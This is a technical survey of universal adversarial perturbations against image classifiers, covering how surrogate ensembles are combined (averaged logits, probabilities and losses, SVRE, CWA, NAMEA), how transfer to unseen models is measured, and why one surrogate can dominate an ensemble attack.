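# Ensemble and class-balanced universal adversarial attacks and their transfer to unseen models

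## Universal perturbations, surrogate models and how transfer is measured

A universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) is a single faint pattern that, when added to almost any photograph, makes an image-recognition network mislabel it. For the older, image-specific kind of perturbation, the attacker computes a new pattern for each photograph. The attacker computes a universal pattern only once and then adds it to each image. Attackers have long been able to make UAPs for networks whose internals they can inspect. It is harder to make one that also works on a network they never had access to, and researchers have tried several approaches, including ensemble attacks and class-balanced perturbations. An ensemble attack optimises the pattern against several networks at once, while a class-balanced perturbation is designed not to rely on a few output classes. Results for both are reported as percentages,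 but not all of these percentages measure the same thing.

### From pixels to a label

An image classifier takes in pixel values and puts out one number for each class it knows, which makes 1,000 numbers for a network trained on ImageNet, the field's standard collection of labelled photographs. These raw scores are the logits. Write zₖ(x) for the logit of class k on image x. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities,

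pₖ(x) = exp(zₖ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ(x)),

and the predicted label, ŷ(x), is the class with the highest probability. Softmax preserves order, so this is also the class with the highest logit. Suppose a picture of a cat gets 4.0 for "cat" and 3.1 for "fox", with everything else far below. A change to the pixels that takes half a point from the first and gives it to the second is enough to flip the label.

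An adversarial perturbation δ is a small change to an image, chosen to make a model give a wrong output. Most work measures its size by the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value, and caps that at a perturbation budget ε. With ε = 10/255, no red, green or blue value on the usual 0–255 scale changes by more than 10. The total change can still be large, because a 224 by 224 colour image has about 150,000 such values and the attacker can raise or lower each one by the full 10. Some papers instead cap the ℓ2 norm, the Euclidean length of the whole change.

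### One pattern for every image

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that one δ can do this for most natural images. (Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues presented the work at the CVPR computer-vision conference in 2017, and later papers usually cite it by that year.) They looked for a δ that meets two conditions:

‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε, and P( ŷ(x + δ) ≠ ŷ(x) ) ≥ 1 − τ for images x drawn at random,

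where τ is the share of images the attacker is prepared to miss. True labels play no part in the definition; only the network's own answers before and after do. The word "universal" refers to images and carries no promise about other networks, a point that the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) makes explicitly.

Their algorithm starts with δ at zero and goes through the training images in turn, skipping any whose label the current δ already changes. For each of the others, it finds the shortest extra step that moves the perturbed image across the nearest decision boundary, the border in pixel space between regions with different labels. It adds that step to δ and shrinks the sum to fit the budget. It repeats these passes until δ fools the desired share of the training images. The algorithm does not search for the best or the smallest δ, and shuffling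 the images produces a different δ each time.

Most later methods state the task as an optimisation. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, give the usual form, which in terms of an expected loss reads:

maximise over δ, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε:  E[ L( f(x + δ), ŷ(x) ) ]

Here f is the network and L is a loss, commonly cross-entropy, that grows as f puts less probability on the label it gave the clean image. In practice the attacker averages the loss over n training images. The attacker maximizes the loss instead of the share of changed labels because that share changes only in jumps and so has no useful gradient. For each small batch of images, the attacker adds δ to the images, computes the gradient of the average loss with respect to δ, updates δ in the direction that increases the loss, and clips every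 entry of δ to the range from −ε to ε.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed perturbations from 10,000 ImageNet training images with ε = 10 on the 0–255 scale, about 4% of the average image's norm. They then tested the perturbations on 50,000 validation images not used to compute them. The predicted label changed for more than 93% of those images on CaffeNet and VGG-F, two of the smaller networks of the day, and for 78% to 84% on four deeper networks. They called the perturbations quasi-imperceptible, but the 2021 survey notes that a distortion of that size is often slightly visible.

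On CaffeNet, random vectors with an ℓ2 norm of 2,000 changed 10% of labels, while a universal perturbation of the same norm changed 85%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues explained the gap by the geometry of the decision boundaries. For many images, they took the direction of the shortest path to the boundary and found that these directions cluster in a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the pixel space. A random vector from the leading 100 dimensions of that subspace fooled the network on nearly 38% of new images. If the boundaries near different images were oriented independently, no single direction could cross so many of them.

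The 2016 success rates are out of date. For five networks of that generation, at the same budget, Zhang and colleagues list an average of 82.5% for the original method and 95.9% for their own.

### Unseen images and unseen models

A universal perturbation must generalise to images outside the set used to compute it. If the attacker has no access to the target network, the perturbation must also generalise to a model that was not used to compute it.

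Universal perturbations transfer more easily to new images than to new models. In the 2016 ℓ∞ experiments, fooling rates on validation images were within two percentage points of those on the images used to compute the perturbation. A perturbation computed from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, still changed GoogLeNet's predicted label for over 30% of validation images. In *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification*, Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023) reached high fooling rates on ResNet-50 with as few as 100 training images, and the rates fell little when they replaced ImageNet with COCO, a different photograph collection. The choice of method still matters when images are scarce. When Zhang and colleagues cut the training set from 10,000 to 500 images, the fooling rate of a plain gradient method on ResNet-152 fell from 90.3% to 18.9%,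 while that of their own method fell from 92.9% to 83.9%.

A surrogate model is one whose gradients the attacker uses to optimise δ, and a target model is one on which the finished δ is tested. Success on a target model is a white-box result if that model was also used in the optimisation, and a black-box result otherwise. Transferability is how far white-box success carries over to black-box targets. The literature uses these terms inconsistently. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020), for example, defines the target model as the network under attack but also uses the term for the network that supplies the gradients, since the two are the same in a white-box attack.

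Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also measured transfer by making one perturbation on each of six networks and testing it on all six. The table below summarizes their results as percentages of validation images whose predicted label changed. For each surrogate, it lists the white-box rate on that network, then the mean, lowest and highest black-box rates over the other five.

| Surrogate | White-box | Black-box mean | Black-box lowest | Black-box highest |
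|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 78.3 | 62.4 | 55.8 (CaffeNet) | 73.1 (VGG-19) |
| VGG-19 | 77.8 | 61.3 | 53.6 (GoogLeNet) | 73.5 (VGG-16) |
| VGG-F | 93.7 | 50.4 | 42.1 (VGG-16 and VGG-19) | 71.8 (CaffeNet) |
| CaffeNet | 93.3 | 49.9 | 39.9 (VGG-16 and VGG-19) | 74.0 (VGG-F) |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0 | 47.1 | 45.5 (VGG-19) | 50.5 (GoogLeNet) |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9 | 42.9 | 39.2 (VGG-16) | 46.2 (VGG-F) |

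Every black-box rate is well above what would be expected from random noise, but below the white-box rate of the same perturbation. Between similar networks such as VGG-16 and VGG-19, the rate drops by only a few points. Transfer is also asymmetric, since the VGG-16 perturbation changes 56.5% of GoogLeNet's labels, while the GoogLeNet perturbation changes 39.2% of VGG-16's. White-box rate is a poor predictor of transfer. The VGG-F perturbation has the highest white-box rate but averages about 50% on the other five networks, while the VGG-16 perturbation averages about 62% despite a white-box rate 15 points lower.

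Newer methods have not closed the gap between white-box and transfer scores. The VGG-19 perturbation of Zhang and colleagues scores 97.8% white-box, 59.9% on GoogLeNet and 55.8% on ResNet-152. The 2016 VGG-19 perturbation originally scored 53.6% and 58.0% on those two models, so the change over nine years is a gain of about six points on GoogLeNet and a loss of about two on ResNet-152. When Zhang and colleagues ran the 2016 algorithm in their own set-up, however, it reached only 36.6% and 30.5%. Different pretrained weights or preprocessing could account for the discrepancy. Their improvement is therefore visible only within their own experiment, where everything except the method stayed the same.

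When an attack uses several surrogates, white-box results can easily be mistaken for transfer. In *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, Hayes and Danezis (2017) trained a network to output universal perturbations. In one experiment, they trained it against VGG-19, DenseNet and ResNet-101 together on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, then tested on the same three classifiers. By the definitions above, all three results are white-box, so they don't show how well the attack would work on a fourth network. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) rightly call a test white-box if the tested model is among the surrogates, however many there are, and black-box otherwise.

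### Targeted and untargeted goals

The attacks described so far are untargeted, so any change of label counts as success. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a target class t in advance and tries to make the model assign every image to it. (The target class is an output label, not to be confused with the target model, which is a network.) *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) writes the condition as f(x + δ) = t for a sufficiently large set of images x, under the same kind of norm bound. The attacker now minimises a loss with respect to t instead of maximising one with respect to ŷ(x).

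Targeted perturbations transfer much worse. Weng and colleagues optimised perturbations directly for each of eight target classes, at ε = 10 and with a loss on the gap between logits. On VGG-19 itself, these sent 79% of images to the chosen class. On DenseNet-121, a black-box model, they sent only about 1% of images to the chosen class but changed 38% of the predicted labels. Transfer to DenseNet-121 was therefore an almost complete failure when measured by images reaching the chosen class, but a moderate success when any label change counts.

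### What the percentages count

Three measures carry most of the published results.

The fooling rate is the share of test images with ŷ(x + δ) ≠ ŷ(x). The targeted fooling rate is the share with ŷ(x + δ) = t. Weng and colleagues exclude images whose true class is t from the targeted rate, since success on those would be meaningless.

Huang and colleagues use a third measure, the relative loss of accuracy, which is the drop in accuracy caused by the perturbation divided by the clean accuracy. They study CLIP, a family of models that classify an image by finding the text description closest to it, and also test the same perturbations on image captioning and question answering. The same ratio can be computed for any task that has a score, including captioning, where a fooling rate would make little sense because the wording of a caption can change without getting worse.

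Suppose a perturbation aims at the class "owl" and someone tests it on ten images.

| Image | True class | Prediction, clean | Prediction, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | cat | owl |
| 2 | cat | cat | owl |
| 3 | dog | dog | owl |
| 4 | dog | dog | fox |
| 5 | car | car | truck |
| 6 | car | car | car |
| 7 | ship | ship | ship |
| 8 | owl | owl | owl |
| 9 | fox | dog | owl |
| 10 | truck | car | truck |

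Seven predictions change (images 1 to 5, 9 and 10), so the fooling rate is 70%. Nine images are not owls, and four of them are classified as "owl" after the perturbation, which gives a targeted fooling rate of 44%. Accuracy drops from 80% to 40%, a relative loss of 50%.

The first and third figures differ because of images 9 and 10, which the model misclassified before the attack. Image 9 goes from one wrong label to another, which raises the fooling rate but doesn't change accuracy. Image 10 goes from a wrong label to the right one, which raises both, so the attack looks stronger by fooling rate but weaker by accuracy. The two measures would be equal on a model with perfect clean accuracy, and they can differ more as clean accuracy falls.

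Which of two attacks ranks higher can depend on the measure. Suppose a second perturbation changes the predictions for images 1 to 6 to wrong labels other than "owl" and leaves the other four unchanged. Its fooling rate is 60%, lower than the first perturbation's 70%, but its relative loss of accuracy is 75%, higher than the first's 50%. It scores zero on the targeted measure.

Other differences in convention also make results hard to compare. Hayes and Danezis report the plain error rate on perturbed images, although their VGG-19 classifier for ImageNet already mislabels 29% of clean images. Relative loss of accuracy can be negative, as in one captioning test by Huang and colleagues, where a competing method's perturbation slightly raised the caption score. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) reports a 67.14% success rate for its targeted attack on ImageNet when only the top-scoring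 class counts, and 95.43% when the top five count. Perturbation budgets vary as well. Weng and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues allow 10/255, while Huang and colleagues allow 12/255, which gives their attack a fifth more room per pixel regardless of method.

Most of this report concerns two changes to the maximisation given earlier. The first replaces the single network f with several surrogates, so that δ has to raise a loss that covers all of them. The questions are whether δ then works better on a network outside the set, and how much weaker it becomes on each network inside. The second change constrains how the effect of δ spreads over the classes, because an unconstrained, untargeted perturbation tends to send a large share of images to a few dominant labels. The question here is whether preventing a perturbation from relying on those labels helps it transfer to new models or only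 weakens it.

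## How several models are combined in one attack

An attacker with several surrogates needs a single gradient for δ. The simplest way to get one is to average the surrogates' logits, probabilities or losses. These three choices generally give different gradients, because the steps from logits to probabilities and from probabilities to loss are nonlinear. Researchers developed all three rules for image-specific perturbations, but the rules also apply to universal ones if the attacker averages the loss over images as well.

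### Three places to average

From here on, a subscript s marks a surrogate. Let zₛ be its logits on the perturbed image, pₛ the probability it gives to the correct class y, and wₛ its weight. The weights sum to one and are usually equal. In an untargeted attack, the attacker maximises one of these:

- averaged probabilities: L = −log( Σₛ wₛ pₛ )
- averaged logits: L = −log( softmax( Σₛ wₛ zₛ ) at class y )
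- averaged losses: L = Σₛ wₛ ( −log pₛ )

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) introduced the first rule. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) proposed the second and included the third for comparison. With one surrogate model, all three rules reduce to ordinary cross-entropy.

The rules differ in how much of each surrogate's gradient reaches δ, which is easiest to see with two classes. Let mₛ be the margin of surrogate s, meaning its logit for the correct class minus its logit for the other class. A negative margin means that δ fools the surrogate. Under every rule the gradient then has the form

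∇L = −Σₛ wₛ cₛ ∇mₛ

so a step along it lowers the margins, and cₛ sets how hard the step pushes on surrogate s. Write p̄ for the average Σₛ wₛ pₛ, and P for the probability of the correct class computed from the averaged logits. The coefficients are:

- averaged probabilities: cₛ = (1 − pₛ) · pₛ / p̄
- averaged logits: cₛ = 1 − P, the same for every surrogate
- averaged losses: cₛ = 1 − pₛ

When losses are averaged, a surrogate that is already wrong gets full weight, while one that is still confident in the right answer gets almost none. Averaging probabilities adds the factor pₛ/p̄, which removes the contribution of surrogates that are already wrong. Averaging logits gives all surrogates the same coefficient. With a thousand classes there are more terms, but the pattern is the same. Each surrogate's contribution also depends on the length of ∇mₛ, which varies between networks, so one surrogate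 can dominate even when the coefficients are equal (the next section gives measurements).

### Two surrogates, two classes

The numbers in this example are invented for this report. Two equally weighted surrogates classify an image with δ added. Surrogate A is badly wrong, with a margin of −30, while surrogate B has a margin of +2 and still gives the correct class a probability of 88%.

| Rule | Combined output for the correct class | Coefficient on A | Coefficient on B |
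|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged probabilities | probability 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Averaged logits | margin −14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Averaged losses | (no combined prediction) | 1.00 | 0.12 |

An attacker who checks the averaged logits would count the attack on this image as successful by a wide margin, although B still classifies the image correctly. The averaged probabilities would also wrongly indicate success, but by a narrower margin.

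The gradients differ more. With averaged losses, which amount to averaged log-probabilities, A has a coefficient of 1.00 and B only 0.12. Many attacks step by the sign of the gradient, so where A and B disagree about a pixel, B decides the direction only if its derivative is more than eight times as large as A's. The loss itself gives little reason to turn to B. Pushing A's margin from −30 to −40 adds 5 to the averaged loss and changes no prediction, while flipping B from +2 to −2 adds only 1. Averaging logits gives B a full share but gives A one too, where it achieves nothing more. Averaging probabilities puts the whole gradient on B. (Liu and colleagues in fact maximise log(1 − p̄) in untargeted attacks, which changes B's coefficient to 0.19 and leaves A's at zero.)

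In a targeted attack, the ranking of the rules can reverse, so that averaging the losses works better than averaging the logits. Suppose the attacker minimises a margin loss, max(r, −10), where r is the strongest rival's logit minus the target class's logit. The loss stops falling once the target class leads by 10, so the optimisation doesn't keep widening the lead on a surrogate that already predicts the target. Let r be −30 on A and +2 on B. Averaging the logits gives r = −14, which is past the threshold, so the gradient is zero and the optimisation stops on this image while B still ranks the rival above the target. If the attacker applies the threshold to each surrogate first and then averages, the loss is (−10 + 2)/2 = −4. Only B contributes a gradient, and the optimisation continues until B passes the threshold too.

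Whether averaging the losses neglects a surrogate that is not yet fooled depends on the loss. An untargeted attack maximises cross-entropy, which has no upper limit, so the optimiser can keep raising the loss on a surrogate that is already wrong. Minimising a loss with a floor prevents this. Universal attacks have used such floors for related reasons. *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (2020) raises only the target class's logit and uses the other logits just to decide where to stop. *Double Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) clamps the loss of each targeted image separately, partly so that no single image dominates the gradient of the shared perturbation. In an ensemble universal attack, a single image or a single model can dominate, because the same perturbation δ has to work for many images on many models.

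### What the first comparisons measured

Liu and colleagues tested averaging the probabilities of several models, using five ImageNet networks: three ResNets, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They took 100 images that all five classified correctly, optimised a separate perturbation for each image against four of the networks, and tested it on the fifth. For the targeted attacks, they chose target classes far in meaning from the true ones.

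In the targeted attacks with a single surrogate, the other networks assigned the target class to at most 4% of the images. With four surrogates, the held-out network assigned it to 38% to 46% of images when it was a ResNet, 24% when it was VGG-16 and 11% when it was GoogLeNet. A held-out ResNet always had two other ResNets among the surrogates, which probably helped. The ensemble perturbations were also larger, with a root-mean-square change of about 30 on the 0–255 scale against about 23, though Liu and colleagues saw no improvement when they enlarged the single-surrogate ones. In the untargeted attacks, the held-out network classified 0% to 6% of images correctly, compared with 5% to 39% for single surrogates, and the ensemble perturbations were smaller than the single-surrogate ones, at about 17. A root-mean-square change of 17 is still well above the usual limits for universal perturbations,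 since a budget of 10/255 caps it at 10.

The targeted ensemble attack did not always work on its own surrogates. VGG-16 predicted the target class for 97% to 99% of images when it was in the ensemble, but the other members did so for only 63% to 90%. Liu and colleagues noted that the objective does not directly require any individual model to predict the target class. The formula supports this, because the factor pₛ/p̄ in a targeted attack favours surrogates that already give the target class a high probability. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001, the first surrogate gets a coefficient about 90 times larger. However, their optimiser would have softened this effect. They computed a separate update for each surrogate with Adam, which rescales gradients by a running estimate of their size, and then added the four updates.

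They also tested the perturbed images on Clarifai.com, a commercial classifier whose training data and architecture they did not know. They judged subjectively that 18% of the targeted images made with an ensemble received a label close to the target, compared with 2% of those made with VGG-16 alone.

Dong and colleagues compared all three rules on Inception-v3, Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet-v2 and ResNet-152. They held out each network in turn and attacked the other three with equal weights at ε = 16/255. They ran each rule with three optimisers: a single step along the sign of the gradient, ten smaller steps, and ten steps with momentum, which accumulates past gradients to keep the direction stable. The table gives the share of 1,000 images that the held-out network misclassified, averaged over the four hold-outs.

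| Rule | One step | Ten steps | Ten steps with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged logits | 40.1 | 57.8 | 78.8 |
| Averaged probabilities | 37.4 | 50.8 | 75.4 |
| Averaged losses | 36.9 | 49.8 | 72.6 |

Averaging logits worked best in all twelve hold-out tests. On the surrogates themselves, averaging probabilities did slightly better in both iterative attacks when ResNet-152 was held out, although Dong and colleagues say that averaging logits was also best in the white-box results. Using an ensemble matters more than the choice of averaging rule. With momentum, averaging logits beat the best single surrogate by 18 to 22 points on every held-out network, while the gap between the best and worst rules averaged about six points.

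Dong and colleagues attribute the advantage of logits to the finer detail they carry about a model's output. The coefficients suggest another reason, that averaging logits never gives negligible weight to a surrogate that still classifies the image correctly. The experiment can't separate the two explanations. Averaging logits became the usual choice, and *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) still adopts it for its "simplicity and effectiveness".

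### An early universal test

These results all concern image-specific perturbations. Hayes and Danezis ran an early test on universal ones in the ensemble experiment mentioned earlier, training their generator on a linear combination of the three classifiers' losses. The table gives each classifier's error rate, in percent, on 10,000 perturbed CIFAR-10 images. Without a perturbation, the rates are 9% for VGG-19, 5% for DenseNet and 6% for ResNet-101.

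| Generator trained on | VGG-19 | DenseNet | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 66.6 | 55.0 | 61.2 |
| DenseNet | 54.3 | 75.0 | 64.8 |
| ResNet-101 | 51.4 | 68.1 | 85.1 |
| All three | 49.9 | 74.2 | 84.9 |

Hayes and Danezis concluded that the ensemble generator fools the classifiers about as often as generators trained on a single model. This holds for DenseNet and ResNet-101, where using the ensemble lowers the error rate by less than a point. On VGG-19, it lowers the error rate by almost 17 points, to slightly below the rates from generators trained only on DenseNet or only on ResNet-101, without VGG-19's gradients.

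Hayes and Danezis use a margin loss with a threshold of zero, which should have worked against this outcome. A surrogate that already misclassifies an image contributes nothing further on that image, so the gradient should shift towards VGG-19 whenever the attack is less successful there than on the other models. They don't give the weights of the combination, and one run on three models isn't enough to tell whether the weights, the gradient sizes or a real conflict between the networks weakened the attack on VGG-19. The test does show that an ensemble can weaken a universal perturbation on one of its own members.

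### Merging gradients instead of outputs

The three rules have a common weakness. Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of their five networks were nearly at right angles to one another. If four gradients are orthogonal and equally long, their average makes an angle of 60 degrees with each of them, so a step of fixed length makes half the progress on each model that the model's own gradient would. Later methods therefore change how the attack gathers and merges the gradients. (Conflict between gradients becomes a bigger problem in large ensembles, a later topic.)

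Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability*, treat the surrogates the way a training algorithm treats a batch of data. Their method, SVRE, first computes the average gradient ḡ over all surrogates at the current perturbed image x. An inner loop then starts from a copy x̃ of that image. At each inner step, the attack picks one surrogate s at random and computes

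g̃ = ∇Lₛ(x̃) − ( ∇Lₛ(x) − ḡ ).

The bracketed term measures how far surrogate s's gradient deviated from the ensemble's at the starting point. Subtracting it removes most of the noise from picking s rather than another surrogate. The attack moves x̃ along the corrected gradient, with momentum. After 16 steps with four surrogates, it discards x̃ and uses the accumulated inner gradient to update x.

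SVRE raised the average black-box success rate from 62.8% with averaged logits to 79.0% when both used plain iterative steps, and from 84.1% to 93.6% when both used momentum, in the same kind of hold-out test and at the same budget that Dong and colleagues used. The gain shrinks as the underlying attack improves, and was 1.3 points with the strongest one, which also averages over shifted, rescaled and padded copies of the image. Each outer step needs 36 gradient computations instead of 4. To check whether the extra computation explained the gain, Xiong and colleagues ran the plain ensemble for longer, and its success on black-box models went down. They tested SVRE only on image-specific perturbations. A universal version would also have noise from the choice of images in each batch, and the correction would remove that noise only if both gradients of surrogate s came from the same images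 as ḡ.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*, start from a theory of what makes a perturbed image transfer. They write the attack as a minimisation and approximate each model's loss by a quadratic around oₛ, the optimum of model s closest to the perturbed image x. The part of the loss that depends on x is then, on average over models,

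½ E[ (x − oₛ)ᵀ Hₛ (x − oₛ) ],

where Hₛ is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how sharply the loss curves. They bound the expectation by E[‖Hₛ‖] · E[‖x − oₛ‖²]. A perturbed image should therefore transfer well if it lies in a flat region and close to an optimum of every model, a combination they call a common weakness. The bound assumes that curvature and distance are uncorrelated across models, which Chen and colleagues defend only as intuitively plausible.

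They can't compute the distances directly, so they bound them in turn by a quantity that falls as the dot products between the surrogates' gradients rise. A mean squared distance can't be negative, so this second bound can hold only where the gradients do not, on balance, agree. It follows naturally at an optimum of the averaged loss, where the surrogates' gradients cancel out. It makes more sense as a way to choose between such optima than as a guide to each step towards one.

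In each iteration, the resulting method, the common weakness attack (CWA), first takes a small step back towards correct classification, using averaged logits. From there it takes one small step towards misclassification for each surrogate in turn, rescaling each gradient to unit length. It then uses the total displacement as the update. The backward step favours flat regions of the loss, because in a sharp region it would change the loss a lot. Taking the surrogates in sequence favours directions common to their gradients, since each gradient is computed where the previous surrogate's step ended. Rescaling prevents a surrogate from dominating the update just because its gradient is longer.

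Chen and colleagues tested the common weakness attack (CWA) on 31 black-box models, using image-specific perturbations at ε = 16/255. Their six surrogates were four ordinary ResNets and two adversarially trained networks, which are trained on perturbed images to resist them. CWA's largest gains came on adversarially trained targets, where it beat earlier methods by up to about 40 points. They argue that averaging gives too little weight to the one surrogate that resembles the target. Their ensemble had only one adversarially trained XCiT, a type of vision transformer, and CWA worked much better than averaging against other XCiTs.

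They also ran one universal test, on object detectors, using a visible patch pasted onto every photograph rather than a UAP. They trained the patch on the detectors YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 and measured mean average precision, a detection score that a successful attack lowers. On the six detectors outside the ensemble, the score averaged 41.1 with a patch trained on YOLOv5 alone, 37.4 with averaged losses and 12.4 with CWA. Adding a second surrogate therefore helped only a little with averaged losses, but much more with CWA. Averaged losses also weakened the patch on YOLOv5 itself, where the score rose from 8.0 to 19.2. Hayes and Danezis's attack weakened similarly on VGG-19. With CWA, the score on YOLOv5 was 2.1, lower than with the patch trained on YOLOv5 alone.

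In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (AAAI 2026), Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) study ensembles that mix convolutional networks (CNNs) with vision transformers (ViTs), which process an image as a sequence of patches. The two kinds tend to rely on different parts of an image. When they placed noise over the regions most important to ResNet-18, a CNN, accuracy fell by up to 30% on CNNs but by less than 10% on ViTs. An unseen model of one kind may therefore depend on regions that a surrogate of the other kind does not use.

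The NAMEA attack computes two gradients per iteration, each through an inner loop over randomly chosen surrogates. The first comes from the whole perturbed image. For the second, the attack uses Grad-CAM, a standard method for mapping which parts of an image support a prediction, to find the regions that matter most to the chosen surrogate. It replaces those regions with random noise, so the surrogate's gradient has to come from the rest of the image. The attack then keeps only the part of the second gradient that falls outside those regions and adds it to the first.

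Zou and colleagues also retested the earlier methods on nine ViTs and eight CNNs. The figures are average success rates in percent.

| Method | ViTs, plain steps | CNNs, plain steps | ViTs, momentum | CNNs, momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 20.3 | 27.6 | 39.3 | 46.3 |
| SVRE | 18.9 | 32.4 | 37.1 | 51.5 |
| CWA | 30.5 | 21.3 | 40.3 | 44.3 |

With plain steps, NAMEA reached 46.7% on the ViTs and 51.0% on the CNNs. SVRE does worse than plain averaging on the ViTs, and CWA does worse on the CNNs, so neither reliably improves on averaging outside its original test conditions. Some of the difference may come from settings tuned for other surrogates. The baseline here is also Liu and colleagues' averaging method, which is weaker than the logit averaging that SVRE and CWA were originally compared with.

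Zou and colleagues tested NAMEA only with image-specific perturbations. It would be the hardest of the three methods to make universal, because the regions it masks depend on where the object is in each photograph, whereas a universal perturbation puts the same pattern in the same place in every photograph.

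## When one model dominates the ensemble

Equally weighted surrogates don't necessarily influence the perturbation equally. Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023) found in *Exploring Non-target Knowledge for Improving Ensemble Universal Adversarial Attacks* that one network can dominate the optimisation while the others contribute little. Most ensemble studies use image-specific perturbations, but this paper deals with universal ones throughout. It is separate from the group's comparative evaluation of the same year.

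Weng and colleagues used VGG-16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 as surrogates and optimised each perturbation on 50,000 ImageNet training images, at ε = 10 on the 0–255 scale. They tested it on the 50,000 validation images, against the surrogates and eight networks not used in the optimisation. Their untargeted attack uses cross-entropy, and their targeted attack uses the margin loss from the earlier two-surrogate example, with a floor at −10. The targeted results are averages over eight target classes.

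### Equal weights, unequal influence

The table gives the results with equal weights, in percent. The untargeted columns show fooling rates and the targeted columns show targeted fooling rates.

| Tested on | Untargeted, averaged logits | Untargeted, averaged losses | Targeted, averaged logits | Targeted, averaged losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 95.77 | 95.94 | 69.66 | 68.97 |
| ResNet-50 | 74.67 | 68.62 | 32.89 | 52.52 |
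| DenseNet-121 | 68.38 | 61.72 | 29.77 | 47.43 |
| Eight unseen networks, mean | 67.75 | 65.07 | 14.26 | 20.69 |

The perturbation is computed with gradients from all three surrogates, but it works far better on VGG-16 than on the other two. With averaged logits, the targeted attack succeeds more than twice as often on VGG-16 as on either of them. Liu and colleagues found a smaller gap with image-specific targeted attacks, which also succeeded more often on VGG-16 than on the rest of their ensemble.

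To look for the cause, Weng and colleagues fed the finished perturbation into each network on its own, without a photograph. Earlier work had found that a universal perturbation supplies the dominant features of a perturbed image, so most of its effect should be visible without one. They then computed the Pearson correlation, over the 1,000 classes, between each network's logits l and the average f of the three networks' logits:

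r(f, l) = cov(f, l) / (σ_f · σ_l)

For the targeted perturbation, the correlation was 1.00 for VGG-16, 0.72 for ResNet-50 and 0.73 for DenseNet-121. For the untargeted perturbation, it was 1.00, 0.76 and 0.69, in the same order. Weng and colleagues concluded that VGG-16 dominates the optimisation.

The scale of the logits can explain why VGG-16's logits have a correlation of 1.00 with the average of the three networks. In the paper's plots, the axis for VGG-16's logits extends to 300 in the targeted attack and 400 in the untargeted one, while the axes for the other two networks stop between 20 and 30. If VGG-16's logits are more than ten times larger than the others, the average is little more than a third of VGG-16's value. The averaged logits are then nearly a scaled copy of VGG-16's, and the correlations of about 0.7 are close to the correlations between VGG-16 and each of the other networks.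 On this reading, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 respond to the perturbation with a ranking of classes broadly similar to VGG-16's, but much more weakly.

The diagnostic also has a high baseline because each network's logits are compared with an average that includes them. Even three uncorrelated sets of logits with equal variance would each have a correlation of 0.58 with their average.

Whether averaged logits or averaged losses work better depends on the kind of attack, as that example suggests. With cross-entropy, averaging losses makes the attack neglect the surrogates that still resist it, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. Switching from averaged logits to averaged losses lowers ResNet-50 by about six points and DenseNet-121 by about seven, and hardly changes VGG-16. With the floor, averaging logits has this effect instead, because VGG-16's huge lead can push the average past the floor. The same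 switch then raises ResNet-50 by almost 20 points and DenseNet-121 by almost 18, again with little change on VGG-16.

The match is good, but Weng and colleagues changed the goal and the loss function at the same time. An untargeted attack with a floor would show whether the floor, rather than the change of goal, reverses the order.

### Matching the surrogates outside the target class

An obvious remedy is to penalise disagreement between the surrogates. Weng and colleagues first tried the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when they are identical:

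KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log( pᵢ / qᵢ )

Let p be the softmax of the averaged logits and pₛ the softmax of surrogate s's logits. Unlike earlier, pₛ here is the whole distribution over classes rather than a single probability. The attack adds Σₛ KL(p ‖ pₛ) to the loss it minimises, which pushes the optimisation towards a perturbation that has the same effect on every surrogate.

Weng and colleagues tracked the logit that each surrogate gave to the target class. The KL term limited VGG-16's dominance for the first 100 to 125 iterations, but then VGG-16's logit rose sharply again.

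Splitting the divergence in two explains why. Let t be the target class. (In an untargeted attack, t stands for whichever class the ensemble currently predicts for the perturbed image, often one of the dominant labels.) Write a for the probability of t under p, and aₛ for its probability under pₛ. Now remove t and rescale the remaining 999 probabilities so that they sum to one again, which gives distributions q and qₛ. Then

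KL(p ‖ pₛ) = [ a log(a/aₛ) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − aₛ)) ] + (1 − a) · KL(q ‖ qₛ)

The bracket compares how much probability the ensemble and the surrogate give to t. The last term compares how they divide the remaining probability among the other classes, and it is multiplied by 1 − a. A successful attack drives a towards 1, which shrinks that term towards zero. If the averaged logit of t leads every other class by 20 points, 1 − a is at most about two in a million, so disagreement over the other 999 classes has almost no effect on the optimisation.

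The bracket can't prevent one model from dominating by itself. It mainly raises the probability of t on surrogates that lag behind, which the attack loss already does. It also has little effect once every surrogate is nearly certain of t, because a logit lead of 20 and a logit lead of 300 both give a probability of almost exactly 1. VGG-16's lead can therefore grow far larger than the others' with almost no change in the KL term.

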